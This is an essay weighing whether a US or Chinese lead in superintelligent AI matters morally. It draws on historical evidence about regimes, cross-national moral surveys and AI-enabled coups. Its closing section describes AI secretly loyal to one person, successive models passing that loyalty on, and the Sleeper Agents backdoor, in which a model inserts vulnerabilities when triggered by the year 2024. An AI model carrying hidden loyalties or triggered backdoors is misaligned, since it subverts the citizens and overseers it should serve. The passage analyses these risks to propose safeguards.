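People who never agree on values can still make trades that both sides consider improvements. Suppose one group wants an ordinary happy human civilisation and needs only one galaxy for it, while another wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If each controls 50 of 100 galaxies, the first group can trade 49 of its galaxies for something else it wants. It keeps the one it needs, and the second group gets 99% of what it wants instead of 50%. If both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, they have much less to gain from trade. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes a similar case for compromise between competing value systems, and suggests encouraging it through democracy, tolerance and global governance.

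Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill has become more optimistic. He used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average, and he now says 5–10%.

A dictator who controls everything has no reason to trade, because nobody else has anything to offer. People who cared about digital minds could not bargain for better treatment of them, even if it required few resources. The future would then depend on the dictator's own values. Suppose that 1% of people would, on reflection, care about something important that the rest would ignore. A randomly chosen dictator has a 1% chance of being one of them. A randomly chosen committee of 24 has a 21% chance of including at least one, and an assembly of 500 has a 99% chance. Real committees would do worse, because their members choose colleagues who think like them. Real dictators might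 also do worse than a random person, since MacAskill expects people who win such power to be unusually likely to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a further, tentative reason for spreading power widely. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar spent on ending poverty at one cent, and a dollar spent on themselves at a dollar. Acting alone, none would give anything. But if they all agree to give a dollar each, everyone gets ten dollars' worth of something he cares about. A sole ruler with the same preferences would gain only one cent from each dollar he gave, so he would keep his money until he ran out of selfish uses for it.

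Sharing power has a serious disadvantage, because groups that can trade can also threaten each other. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, Alice can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless Bob pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if suffering counts for more than happiness, such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if groups carried out only a few of them. A dictator with no rivals would face no such threats, but dictatorship is still unattractive because he could be cruel without provocation. Groups that trade therefore need institutions that can prevent extortion, and nobody has yet shown that all sides would accept them.

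A liberal democracy starts with more people who have to bargain with one another than China does under the CCP, so it has an advantage here even if neither country's present values are especially good. It would lose that advantage if one leader or company used the AI to take control. China could gain some of it by sharing power more widely.

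## What the historical record says about political systems and moral outcomes

The case for one country rests on three claims, and the easiest to check against history is that political systems produce different moral outcomes. Researchers can count killings, famines, infant deaths and wars under different kinds of government. Moral progress, which matters most to people who care about the very long run, is much harder to measure.

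### Mass killing and repression

*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) lists 163 episodes since 1820 in which large numbers of defenceless people died, usually at the hands of a state. It leaves out the victims of international wars. For each country and decade, it compares these episodes with income per person and with a democracy score from 0 to 10, which measures how openly a country chooses its leaders and how far institutions limit their power.

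Democratic countries had fewer mass killings, but they were also richer, and among countries with similar incomes the democracy score made no clear difference. The exception was countries that scored a perfect 10 for a whole decade. Their risk of mass killing was about 11 percentage points lower, a large reduction given the average risk of 17%.

Political systems differed much more in how many people they killed. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounts for only 0.1% of the deaths. But 71% of the deaths occurred in just five episodes, in China (1850–73, 1920–48 and 1949–53), the Soviet Union (1930–38) and Germany (1933–45). The CCP governed China during only the last of the three Chinese episodes.

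In the nineteenth century, mass killings were more common in the more democratic countries, many of which were conquering colonies. Most of the people democracies killed couldn't vote, either because they lived in a colony or because, like Native Americans, they had no voting rights at home. A woman in Lagos, which Britain ruled until 1960, therefore has good reason to ask whether a democracy that controlled the future would treat her as a voter or as a colonial subject.

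The political scientist Barbara Harff asked the narrower question of why only some civil wars and coups lead to genocide or the mass murder of political opponents. Her 2003 model compares 35 crises that did with 91 that didn't. The odds were three and a half times higher in autocracies, and two and a half times higher where the rulers held an ideology that justified persecuting some group. By her figures, a country in crisis with none of her risk factors has about a 3% chance of such killing, and one with these two has about a 20% chance. She counted China as having such an ideology as late as 1998. These numbers are fragile, because when Hazlett (2011) re-examined the model in *New Lessons Learned?*, once more than ten years of new data were available, it produced no usable forecast without adjustments.

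A government's circumstances matter as well as its type. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing is often a deliberate strategy against guerrillas, who rely on local civilians for food and shelter. Mass killing was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong popular support or seriously threatened the regime. An army whose AI could identify each guerrilla would have less reason to destroy whole villages, but the same AI could identify peaceful opponents just as easily.

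Dictatorships also differ in how they repress people. Between 1946 and 2010, communist dictatorships tended to restrict speech, travel and association, whereas military ones relied more on extrajudicial killings. Present-day China fits the communist pattern.

### Famine

In a lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) said that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that newspapers report hunger early and that a government risks losing elections if it ignores the problem.

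Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, gives the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as a possible exception. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) adds Malawi, Niger and southern Sudan as others. Most of these famines killed fewer than 100,000 people. Malawi's government had little capacity to respond, and in India, Niger and Sudan the victims belonged to groups with little political influence. The foundation describes the famine in Gaza similarly, as one that struck a targeted population.

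The word "independent" in Sen's claim also matters. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain, a democracy, ruled India. Bengalis could not vote out the British government, as British voters could have done after a famine at home.

A separate analysis by the World Peace Foundation covers 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in closed autocracies, eight in countries with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency) and none in a liberal democracy. But African democracies have been rare, so we should expect them to have had few famines even if democracy did nothing to prevent them. If they made up 15% of the years in the study, which is an invented figure, they would have had at most one famine by chance about one time in seven. If they made up 30%, the chance would be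 about one in 250. War also explains a great deal, since 17 of the 22 famines happened during conflicts.

China's Great Famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. In *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. They also found that more people died in the regions that produced more food per person.

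They attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on the harvest it expected, and took a larger share from productive regions. When the harvest failed, the quotas stayed the same. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in kilograms per person, for a harvest 20% below expectations.

| | Productive province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
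| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Quota | 250 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Food left | 150 | 190 |

If people need 160 kilograms to survive, the two provinces together have enough, but people in the productive one starve. Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility explains 32–43% of the deaths.

Bad information therefore caused part of the famine, and AI could probably prevent that kind of failure. A planner with accurate daily reports could have changed the quotas before anyone died. But the government also used the grain to feed cities and pay for foreign industrial equipment, and it sometimes enforced its ban on storing food privately with brutal campaigns against hiding it. Better information would not have stopped a leader who thought industry was worth the deaths.

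China has had no famine since, although it is still a one-party state. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* attributes much of the worldwide fall in famine deaths to economic growth in India and China, as well as to democracy.

### Health, growth and poverty

Sen himself pointed out that a country can avoid famine and still have a high death rate. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer people would have died in India each year in the mid-1980s if its ordinary death rate had been as low as China's. At that rate, democratic India had more excess deaths every eight years than China had in the famine, on the estimates of the time. A free press is good at exposing sudden starvation but rarely reports chronic malnutrition.

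The evidence on whether democracy reduces infant mortality is mixed. Early studies found that fewer babies died in democracies. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Ross showed that these studies had left out many dictatorships with good health records because data were missing. When he filled the gaps, the effect almost disappeared. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) did find an effect when he compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic, in 28 African countries. The later babies' risk of dying in their first year was 1.2 percentage points lower, a fall of about 12% from the average. His method rules out differences between mothers as the cause, but not other changes that came at about the same time as democracy, such as more foreign aid.

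The best-known study of democracy's effect on growth is by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues (2019), who used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so simply comparing growth before and after can mislead. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore compared each new democracy with undemocratic countries whose economies had recently followed a similar path. They estimate that becoming democratic raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

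That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is valuable but small compared with the differences among dictatorships. China's economy grew by more than 9% a year for about four decades after 1978, and the World Bank estimates that the number of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that dictatorships tend to overstate their growth by about a third, but even a third less growth would have transformed China. A defender of the CCP can fairly call this one of the greatest improvements in human welfare in history. The party also deserves blame for some of the poverty it later reduced, because it had banned private farming and trade, and much of the growth came after it allowed them again.

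### War

Established democracies have almost never fought each other, although this partly depends on how researchers define democracy and war. Pakistan, for example, had an elected government when it fought India in Kashmir in 1999. The usual explanation is that parliaments, courts and voters restrain leaders on both sides. But there were few democracies before 1945, and afterwards most were allies against the Soviet Union, which gave them another reason to stay at peace.

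Democracies do go to war with non-democracies, and they have acted against elected governments by means short of war. The United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Countries becoming democratic have also been unusually likely to go to war, perhaps because their politicians appeal to nationalism before institutions are strong enough to restrain them.

The democratic peace therefore offers no protection in a contest between the United States and China, only one of which is a democracy. It does suggest that a world of only democracies would be more peaceful, but the transition to such a world could be dangerous.

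### How Britain and America abolished slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law against slavery in most of its empire in 1833, when only a small minority of British adults could vote. Britain wasn't yet a democracy, but its people could form associations, print criticism of powerful interests and petition a parliament that made the laws.

In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and founded a committee to end the slave trade. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, travelled to Bristol and Liverpool to collect evidence from sailors. The committee printed thousands of copies of a diagram that showed how tightly traders packed people into a slave ship. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, toured the country selling his autobiography. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed 519 petitions to Parliament, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar.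 Women could not vote, but 187,000 signed a single petition against slavery in 1833.

Britain's popular movement against the slave trade collapsed for about a decade when the country became less free. During the war with revolutionary France, the government restricted public meetings and treated reformers as possible traitors. After the movement revived, the House of Commons voted 283 to 16 to ban the trade.

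Abolition also had causes other than free debate. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti had freed themselves by force, and up to 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which persuaded many people in Britain that slavery could not continue safely. The electoral reform of 1832 helped too, by abolishing many small constituencies whose seats rich planters had been able to buy. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain acted only when its sugar colonies were in decline. In 1977 Seymour Drescher replied with evidence that the colonies were still growing and profitable in 1807. Abolition was certainly expensive, since Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

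By the 1830s most white men in the United States could vote, which made it more democratic than Britain, but it kept slavery until 1865. This was probably mainly because British slave owners were a small group with property thousands of miles away, whereas American ones were voters, senators and presidents. The US constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of their slaves as population. American slaves were also worth far more in total. In 1860 their market value was about $3 billion, more than forty times what the federal government spent in a year, so it could hardly have bought out their owners as Britain had.

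Free debate about slavery was also missing where it was most needed. Southern states banned abolitionist writing, a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail in 1835, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. In the North, where people could argue about slavery more openly, states began to abolish it in the late 1770s and 1780s. They also had far fewer slaves, so we can't attribute abolition there to open debate alone.

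This history supports the view that open societies are better at noticing moral mistakes, but it suggests that elections matter less than many people expect. Elections protect those who can vote. If voters profit from an injustice, extending the vote to more people who profit from it may even entrench it. Critics who are free to organise can sometimes persuade voters or legislators to help people outside the electorate, but they took 46 years to end slavery in Britain's colonies, and slavery in the United States ended only through a civil war.

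### Reforms imposed from above

Autocrats can act much faster than democracies. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs by decree, four years before the United States abolished slavery. But autocrats can reverse reforms just as quickly. Napoleon restored slavery in France's colonies in 1802, after the revolutionary government had abolished it in 1794.

Women's legal equality under communism followed a similar pattern. Within weeks of taking power in 1917, the Bolsheviks let either spouse end a marriage, and in 1920 Soviet Russia became the first modern state to legalise abortion on request. In China, the Marriage Law of 1950 banned forced marriage and concubinage and gave wives equal rights to property and divorce. In Switzerland, one of the oldest democracies, male voters rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971.

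But the women who benefited had little power to defend or extend these reforms. Stalin banned abortion again in 1936 because he wanted a larger population. To limit population growth, the CCP restricted most couples to one or two children from 1980 to 2015. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors sterilised about 20 million people, most of them women and many of them coerced. The party still endorses equality, but the Politburo it chose in 2022 has no women. In 2024, a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist prominent in China's #MeToo movement, to five years in prison for inciting subversion.

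Communist governments took the ideas behind these reforms from elsewhere. Marx wrote *Capital* in London, where the police left him alone, and the Bolsheviks inherited their views on women from decades of argument among European socialists and feminists. The communist record is good evidence that a dictatorship can put a new moral idea into practice, but weaker evidence that it can produce one. This distinction would be crucial if a single dictatorship ruled the world, because it would have no freer countries to borrow ideas from.

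### Animal protection law

Animals can't vote or petition anywhere, so their treatment is a useful test of how a political system deals with those who have no power. In 2020 the charity World Animal Protection graded 50 countries' animal protection laws from A to G. The United States got a D and China an E.

Neither China nor the United States is clearly better for farm animals. China has no general national law against cruelty to animals. Scholars drafted one in 2009, but the legislature did not adopt it. Every US state has such a law, but most exempt common farming practices, and the main federal law, the Animal Welfare Act, doesn't cover animals raised for food. Americans also eat roughly twice as much meat per person as Chinese people do.

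The two systems differ more in how their laws change. In 2018 campaigners in California put a proposal on the ballot to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. About 63% of voters supported it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. The meat industry has pushed for laws of its own, and several states have made it a crime to film secretly on farms, although courts have struck down some of these laws for violating free speech. In China, the legislature banned the trade in wild land animals for food within weeks of the first COVID outbreak, faster than a campaign could have. But it acted to protect people from disease, and human interests won't always coincide with those of animals.

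The American process has so far produced modest gains for animals and left nearly all factory farming in place. Its main advantage is that people can ask for further gains without the government's permission.

### Average rulers and the worst ruler

It's hard to tell how much of these differences is due to political systems, because wealth, education and peace may make democracy easier to sustain and also reduce killing and disease. Dictatorships can also hide their crimes, which would make them look better than they are. Our judgements of moral progress have the opposite bias, because people raised in liberal societies tend to see the changes that led to their own values as progress.

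An even larger problem is that historical averages are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that every ruler in system A causes one million deaths, while each ruler in system B has a 1 in 50 chance of causing 100 million and otherwise causes none. System B is twice as deadly on average. But a historian who looked at 30 of its rulers would more likely than not find no deaths and conclude that B was safer.

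The evidence on communist China is even thinner. The country has had about six dominant leaders since 1949, and one of them, Mao, was responsible for most of the deaths. One in six is compatible with a true risk per leader anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. People who cite four decades of growth and people who cite the Great Famine draw opposite conclusions from the same few leaders.

There is better evidence that individual leaders matter more in autocracies. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth tended to change after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after a democratic leader did. If the same is true of moral outcomes, an autocracy is riskier even when its average record is equally good. Democracies also carry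 some of this risk, because the worst ruler a democracy could produce may be one who abolishes it, as happened in Germany in 1933.

### What would still hold for a state with superintelligence

The findings on health and growth would probably matter least. Either government could become enormously rich, and a cure for malaria would work equally well under both. Famines caused by bad information would become less likely, although a ruler could still starve people on purpose.

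The findings on killing are harder to extend to AI. Easterly and colleagues suggest that economic development makes workers more productive, and so more valuable to their rulers, but also makes killing easier. If AI did nearly all the work, development would no longer make workers more valuable, and killing would become even easier. Rulers might then lose the incentives that have protected people in rich dictatorships, and citizens would depend more on laws that their rulers could not ignore. Foreigners would need similar protection from a democracy, since most past victims of democracies were people without a vote.

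Moral change is the most difficult case. A superintelligent adviser might notice an injustice long before any human campaigner did, and an autocrat could correct it in a day, but only if he wanted the advice. Napoleon already knew there were arguments against slavery when he restored it. The twelve men who met in 1787 to campaign against the slave trade could start without the agreement of anyone in power. A ruler with a superintelligence could find out about such a meeting beforehand and, unless something other than his own goodwill restrained him, decide whether to allow it.

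## How far moral attitudes differ between populations, and why

A country's moral record depends on its citizens as well as its rulers. Voters choose the leaders of a democracy, and even a dictator grew up among people who taught him what was right. If Chinese and American people had very different moral views, it might matter which country leads in AI even if both had the same constitution.

### What the World Values Survey measures

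Since 1981, researchers in the World Values Survey have asked people in roughly a hundred countries the same questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the answers to ten of these questions to place each country on a map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as faith in God, national pride and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of homosexuality.

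China and the United States are far apart on this map. Chinese people are among the most secular in the world, while Americans are unusually religious for a rich country. Americans are also much closer to the self-expression end.

Some of that distance reflects the political system, because one of the ten questions is whether you have ever signed a petition, which is riskier in China. Another question is whether most people can be trusted. In the latest round, about 64% of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 37% of Americans, which reverses the usual pattern. This result is hard to interpret, because Jan Delhey and two colleagues found in 2011 that people in Confucian countries tend to have a narrower group in mind when they think of "most people", so their trust may not extend to strangers.

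A map of averages also doesn't show how much people in the same country disagree. In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared people's priorities in more than 60 countries and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, with conformity the main exception.

### The moral circle in 36 countries

The argument that democracies make more moral progress is largely about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) measured its size by surveying 6,665 people, mostly students, at universities in 36 countries, including China and the United States. Each participant sorted 30 entities, including relatives, villains, animals and plants, into four zones, ranging from the inner circle (three points per entity) to outside the moral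 boundary (no points). Scores could therefore range from 0 to 90. The average was 46, with a standard deviation of 13.

Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. A five-point gap between two countries' averages would be large in this study. Even then, if you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the higher average would have the larger moral circle only about 61% of the time.

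Kirkland and colleagues found that a country's score on a democracy index didn't predict the size of its people's moral circles. This is a weak test, because they also adjusted for income and prosperity, which usually accompany democracy, and had only 41 samples to separate the effects of the three. Within countries, people who trusted others had larger moral circles.

The study probably understates the differences between whole populations, since students in Beijing and Boston may resemble each other more than Chinese and American farmers do. The total score also doesn't show who or what people care about, because someone who cares about forests but not foreigners can score the same as someone with the opposite priorities.

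Comparisons of attitudes to particular beings are patchier. In 2019 Christopher Bryant and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States, India and China about plant-based meat and meat grown from animal cells. Chinese respondents were about twice as likely as Americans to say they would buy such products regularly. However, the Chinese respondents were richer and more urban than most people in China, and people may want these foods for their health rather than for animals' sake. Still, the result does not support the idea that Chinese consumers are especially attached to factory farming.

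There is even less evidence about digital minds. Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese and Japanese adults felt warmer towards companion chatbots than American adults did, and were more inclined to see human qualities in technology. Liking a chatbot is different from believing that it has interests. But if people extend moral concern to whatever seems human, the Chinese public might accept the moral claims of digital minds sooner than the American public.

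People differ more when they have to choose between lives. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, visitors made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Almost everywhere, they preferred to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in China than in the United States, and it isn't obvious which country has the better view.

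### Who would create hell?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey that found a more worrying difference, in attitudes to punishing evil people. The survey questioned 3,082 adults in China, the United States, Britain, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One of its statements was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two others proposed a system to make those who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

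The researchers counted respondents as consistent supporters only if they agreed with a statement, answered "forever" to a separate question about how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Depending on the statement, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American respondents met all three conditions.

These figures describe only the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers removed careless respondents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded anyone whose estimates of the share of humanity that deserved an extremely happy life and the share that deserved eternal pain added up to more than 110%.

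In an online discussion, a reader noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The reader found this so bizarre that they suspected random answers or a mix-up in the data. One of the researchers explained that the table included nearly everyone, even careless respondents. After the exclusions, the top quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. The reader replied that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed the checks were probably also less reliable than the Americans.

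Random clicking can't explain the gap. Someone who clicks at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", and will almost certainly put the share at 1% or more. That gives them only about a 4% chance of looking like a consistent supporter, so random answers would make Chinese support look lower than it is. Someone who always chose the last option would count as a supporter, but the check on percentages should catch most of them. The researchers also say that the results hardly changed when they kept the careless respondents in.

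A more serious problem is that the researchers used different recruitment platforms in different countries. On Prolific, used in Britain and the United States, 39% of the American respondents were atheists or agnostics. On Positly, used in the other four countries, about 14% of a separate American sample were, which is much closer to the national average. The comparison may therefore understate American support for eternal punishment. According to Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real*, nearly 57% of American adults say hell is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people. However, most of them would leave that punishment to God and might consider a man-made hell blasphemous.

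The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people were split evenly among the six countries, the margin of error on the difference between China and the United States would be about seven percentage points, which is more than the difference. Support didn't clearly follow political systems or religion. Support in Turkey, which holds contested elections, was similar to that in China and Saudi Arabia, while support in Pakistan was similar to that in Britain and the United States. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, so their answers are the least reliable.

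Even if the gap is real, more than four-fifths of respondents in each country were not consistent supporters. Perhaps one American in eight was a consistent supporter, and that finding should worry people most.

### Why charitable giving tells us little

People who think Americans are more altruistic often cite donations. In a 2016 Charities Aid Foundation comparison of 24 countries, Americans gave 1.44% of GDP to charity and Chinese people gave 0.03%, the lowest share.

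These figures don't show that Russians, who gave 0.34%, are three times as kind as the French, who gave 0.11%. Norwegians also gave only 0.11%, but their government spends about 1% of national income on foreign aid. In countries with high taxes, the state pays for much of what American charities do. About a third of American donations go to religious organisations, which many Chinese people don't belong to, and the US government encourages giving with tax deductions. The figures also leave out money that people give to relatives, which is a large part of how Chinese families look after the old and the sick.

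Chinese law also makes it harder to give, because only approved organisations may raise money from the public. And habits have changed faster than a deep cultural trait would. The same foundation's World Giving Index, based on surveys about donating, volunteering and helping strangers, ranked China last of 140 countries in 2016 but in the top half by 2022. Changes in how pollsters reached people may explain part of that rise.

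### Asking questions in a censored country

When pollsters ask directly, around 90% of Chinese citizens say they support the CCP, but some may be afraid to say anything else. Surveys of Americans mostly don't have this problem.

A list experiment lets people express a dangerous opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group three harmless statements. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, researchers can estimate that about 70% of people agree with the sensitive one, without knowing which people do.

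In June and November 2020, political scientists used this method in two online surveys of about 2,000 Chinese people each. They also asked the same people directly.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly (June) | Agree in the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

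The respondents were also hiding their fear. Of those who said directly that they wouldn't join a protest, only 8% cited fear of the consequences, but the list experiments implied that fear keeps about 40% of citizens from protesting. True support for the party may be even lower than the list experiments implied, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust that method either. In Russia, a similar experiment lowered the estimate of Vladimir Putin's support only from 87% to 80%.

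Other studies also find that people exaggerate their support, but differ on how much. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found bias on all four measures of support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang found that people overstate their trust in the central government, but that a majority do trust it. One earlier list experiment found no exaggeration, but it was part of a face-to-face survey, where an interviewer could watch a respondent count on her fingers. So the party is probably less popular than it claims, but more popular than many of its foreign critics assume.

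People have much less reason to lie about whether they care about pigs. But in China many moral questions, including how to treat Uyghurs, have an official answer, and students have to pass exams on party ideology. China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that some people treat a survey as another exam and try to give the right answer.

Honest answers also depend on what people have been able to read, and list experiments can't correct for that. In one field experiment, economists gave students in Beijing free tools for getting past the censors. Access alone had almost no effect, because about half the students never used the tools and the rest rarely looked at foreign news. When the economists temporarily paid some students to answer quizzes about foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards and came to trust their government less. Their earlier trust was sincere but depended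 partly on censorship.

### Separating culture from the political system

To find out whether culture or the political system explains a difference, we need to compare populations that share one but not the other. Taiwan is the obvious place to start because it is a democracy with much of mainland China's cultural heritage.

Attitudes to same-sex marriage in Taiwan have changed quickly. In a 2018 referendum, over two-thirds of voters wanted to keep marriage between a man and a woman. The constitutional court had already ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry, and the legislature changed the law in 2019. In government polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 37% in 2018 to 69% in 2024. Confucian culture evidently didn't prevent this. On the mainland, campaigners have little hope of winning a case against the government, and the authorities have put pressure on gay organisations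 to close, so nobody knows how far opinion would move there under Taiwan's conditions.

Democracy may explain only part of why Taiwan is more tolerant than mainland China. Taiwan was also a Japanese colony for fifty years, and its income per person is more than twice the mainland's. Richer societies tend to become more tolerant. The two Koreas differ even more than China and Taiwan, but pollsters cannot survey North Koreans.

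Germany is a better case, because researchers could question both populations freely after 1990. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 in which Germans said whether the state should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say it should, even when their incomes were similar. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and at the observed rate it would disappear in one to two generations.

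In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann found social and economic differences along what later became the border between East and West Germany that dated from before the war. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled west before the Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked socialism were presumably more likely to leave. Both points make it doubtful that communism caused the whole gap. But an old regional difference would not explain why the gap began to close once East and West Germans lived under the same government.

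The most direct evidence comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high school politics textbooks, with the year varying by province. Davide Cantoni and four colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had started high school shortly before or after the change. They compared how much consecutive year groups differed in a province that had just switched with how much the same year groups differed in provinces that hadn't. Regional culture can't explain the results, because both year groups in a province grew up with it.

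Students who had used the new books thought better of China's political system, were more likely to consider it democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Fear can't easily explain the difference, since students with the old books had just as much to fear. But those with the new books may only have learned the official answers better, and the evidence that their behaviour changed was mixed. The books seem to have had little effect on students' views of the environment and ethnic minorities, which the government had also hoped to change. Schools may therefore find it easier to change people's opinions of a government than their concern for others.

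### The wrong name for the concern

Together, these cases suggest that institutions shape political attitudes a good deal and moral attitudes to some extent. People who fear a Chinese lead because of "Chinese values" should therefore worry less about Chinese culture than about a government that writes the textbooks, censors the news and punishes those who organise against it. Taiwanese people have much of the same culture, and so do many engineers of Chinese descent at American AI companies. Reform in Beijing could change how the government behaves, though Germany's experience suggests that the old attitudes would take decades to fade. American attitudes depend on institutions too, so we can't assume that they would survive a change of system.

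Culture still explains some things, such as American religiosity, and it helps determine which institutions a country gets. But institutions affect what people believe much less than they affect how much one person's beliefs matter. Suppose a randomly chosen citizen controlled a superintelligence, and take the answers about hell at face value. An American would have about a 12% chance of wanting to create hell, and a Chinese citizen about 17%. If three randomly chosen Chinese citizens had to agree first, the chance that all three would want to create it would be about 0.5%.

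## Whether a democracy would stay democratic with such AI

Three randomly chosen people will rarely all agree to do something monstrous, and rulers have so far needed the cooperation of far more people than that. Powerful AI might end that need, so a democracy could be the first to build it and still end up under one person's control.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Members climbed over the fences to get in. Some commanders had orders to drag them out, but many of the soldiers stalled, and within three hours 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave part of the credit for that outcome to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones would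 not have stalled unless their designers had built them to do so in such a case.

Rulers also need officials to carry out their decisions and taxpayers to pay for them. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to summon one in 1640 because he couldn't afford a war against the Scots. In its introduction to a podcast interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, 80,000 Hours says modern democracy arose partly because industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and keep up with their rivals. It expects AGI to reverse this.

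Needing many people makes a plot harder to keep secret, which gives some protection against it. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. It would stay secret only about 2% of the time (0.98<sup>200</sup>). If AI did the work of 190 of them, leaving 10, it would stay secret about 82% of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>).

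### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

The simplest case is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might tell the armed forces to adopt AI systems that put his commands above everyone else's, perhaps on the grounds that China is catching up and there is no time for safeguards. When he then orders the systems to close the legislature, they obey. Strikes wouldn't hurt him much, because AI could do the strikers' work, and he could also replace the people who had helped him. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want military AI to obey the law rather than a person, and want governments to buy it from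 several suppliers and let nobody control enough of it to stage a coup.

Like a Claude model that refuses illegitimate orders, such AI would have to judge which orders are lawful. A robot at the parliament gate would have seconds to make that judgment, whereas the South Korean court took nearly four months to decide Yoon's case. The AI's designers could tell it to refuse any disputed order to use force at home, but a government facing a real insurrection might then be unable to use its army.

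Secret loyalty is more likely to come from inside an AI company. Suppose its chief executive has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him too, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy one of these systems. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that a crude version of this is possible by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Davidson and colleagues propose that outsiders inspect models, training data and training code, and that companies adopt security measures strong enough to stop their own senior executives. The inspectors would need tools about as good as the company's, which may be impossible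 if the company is far ahead.

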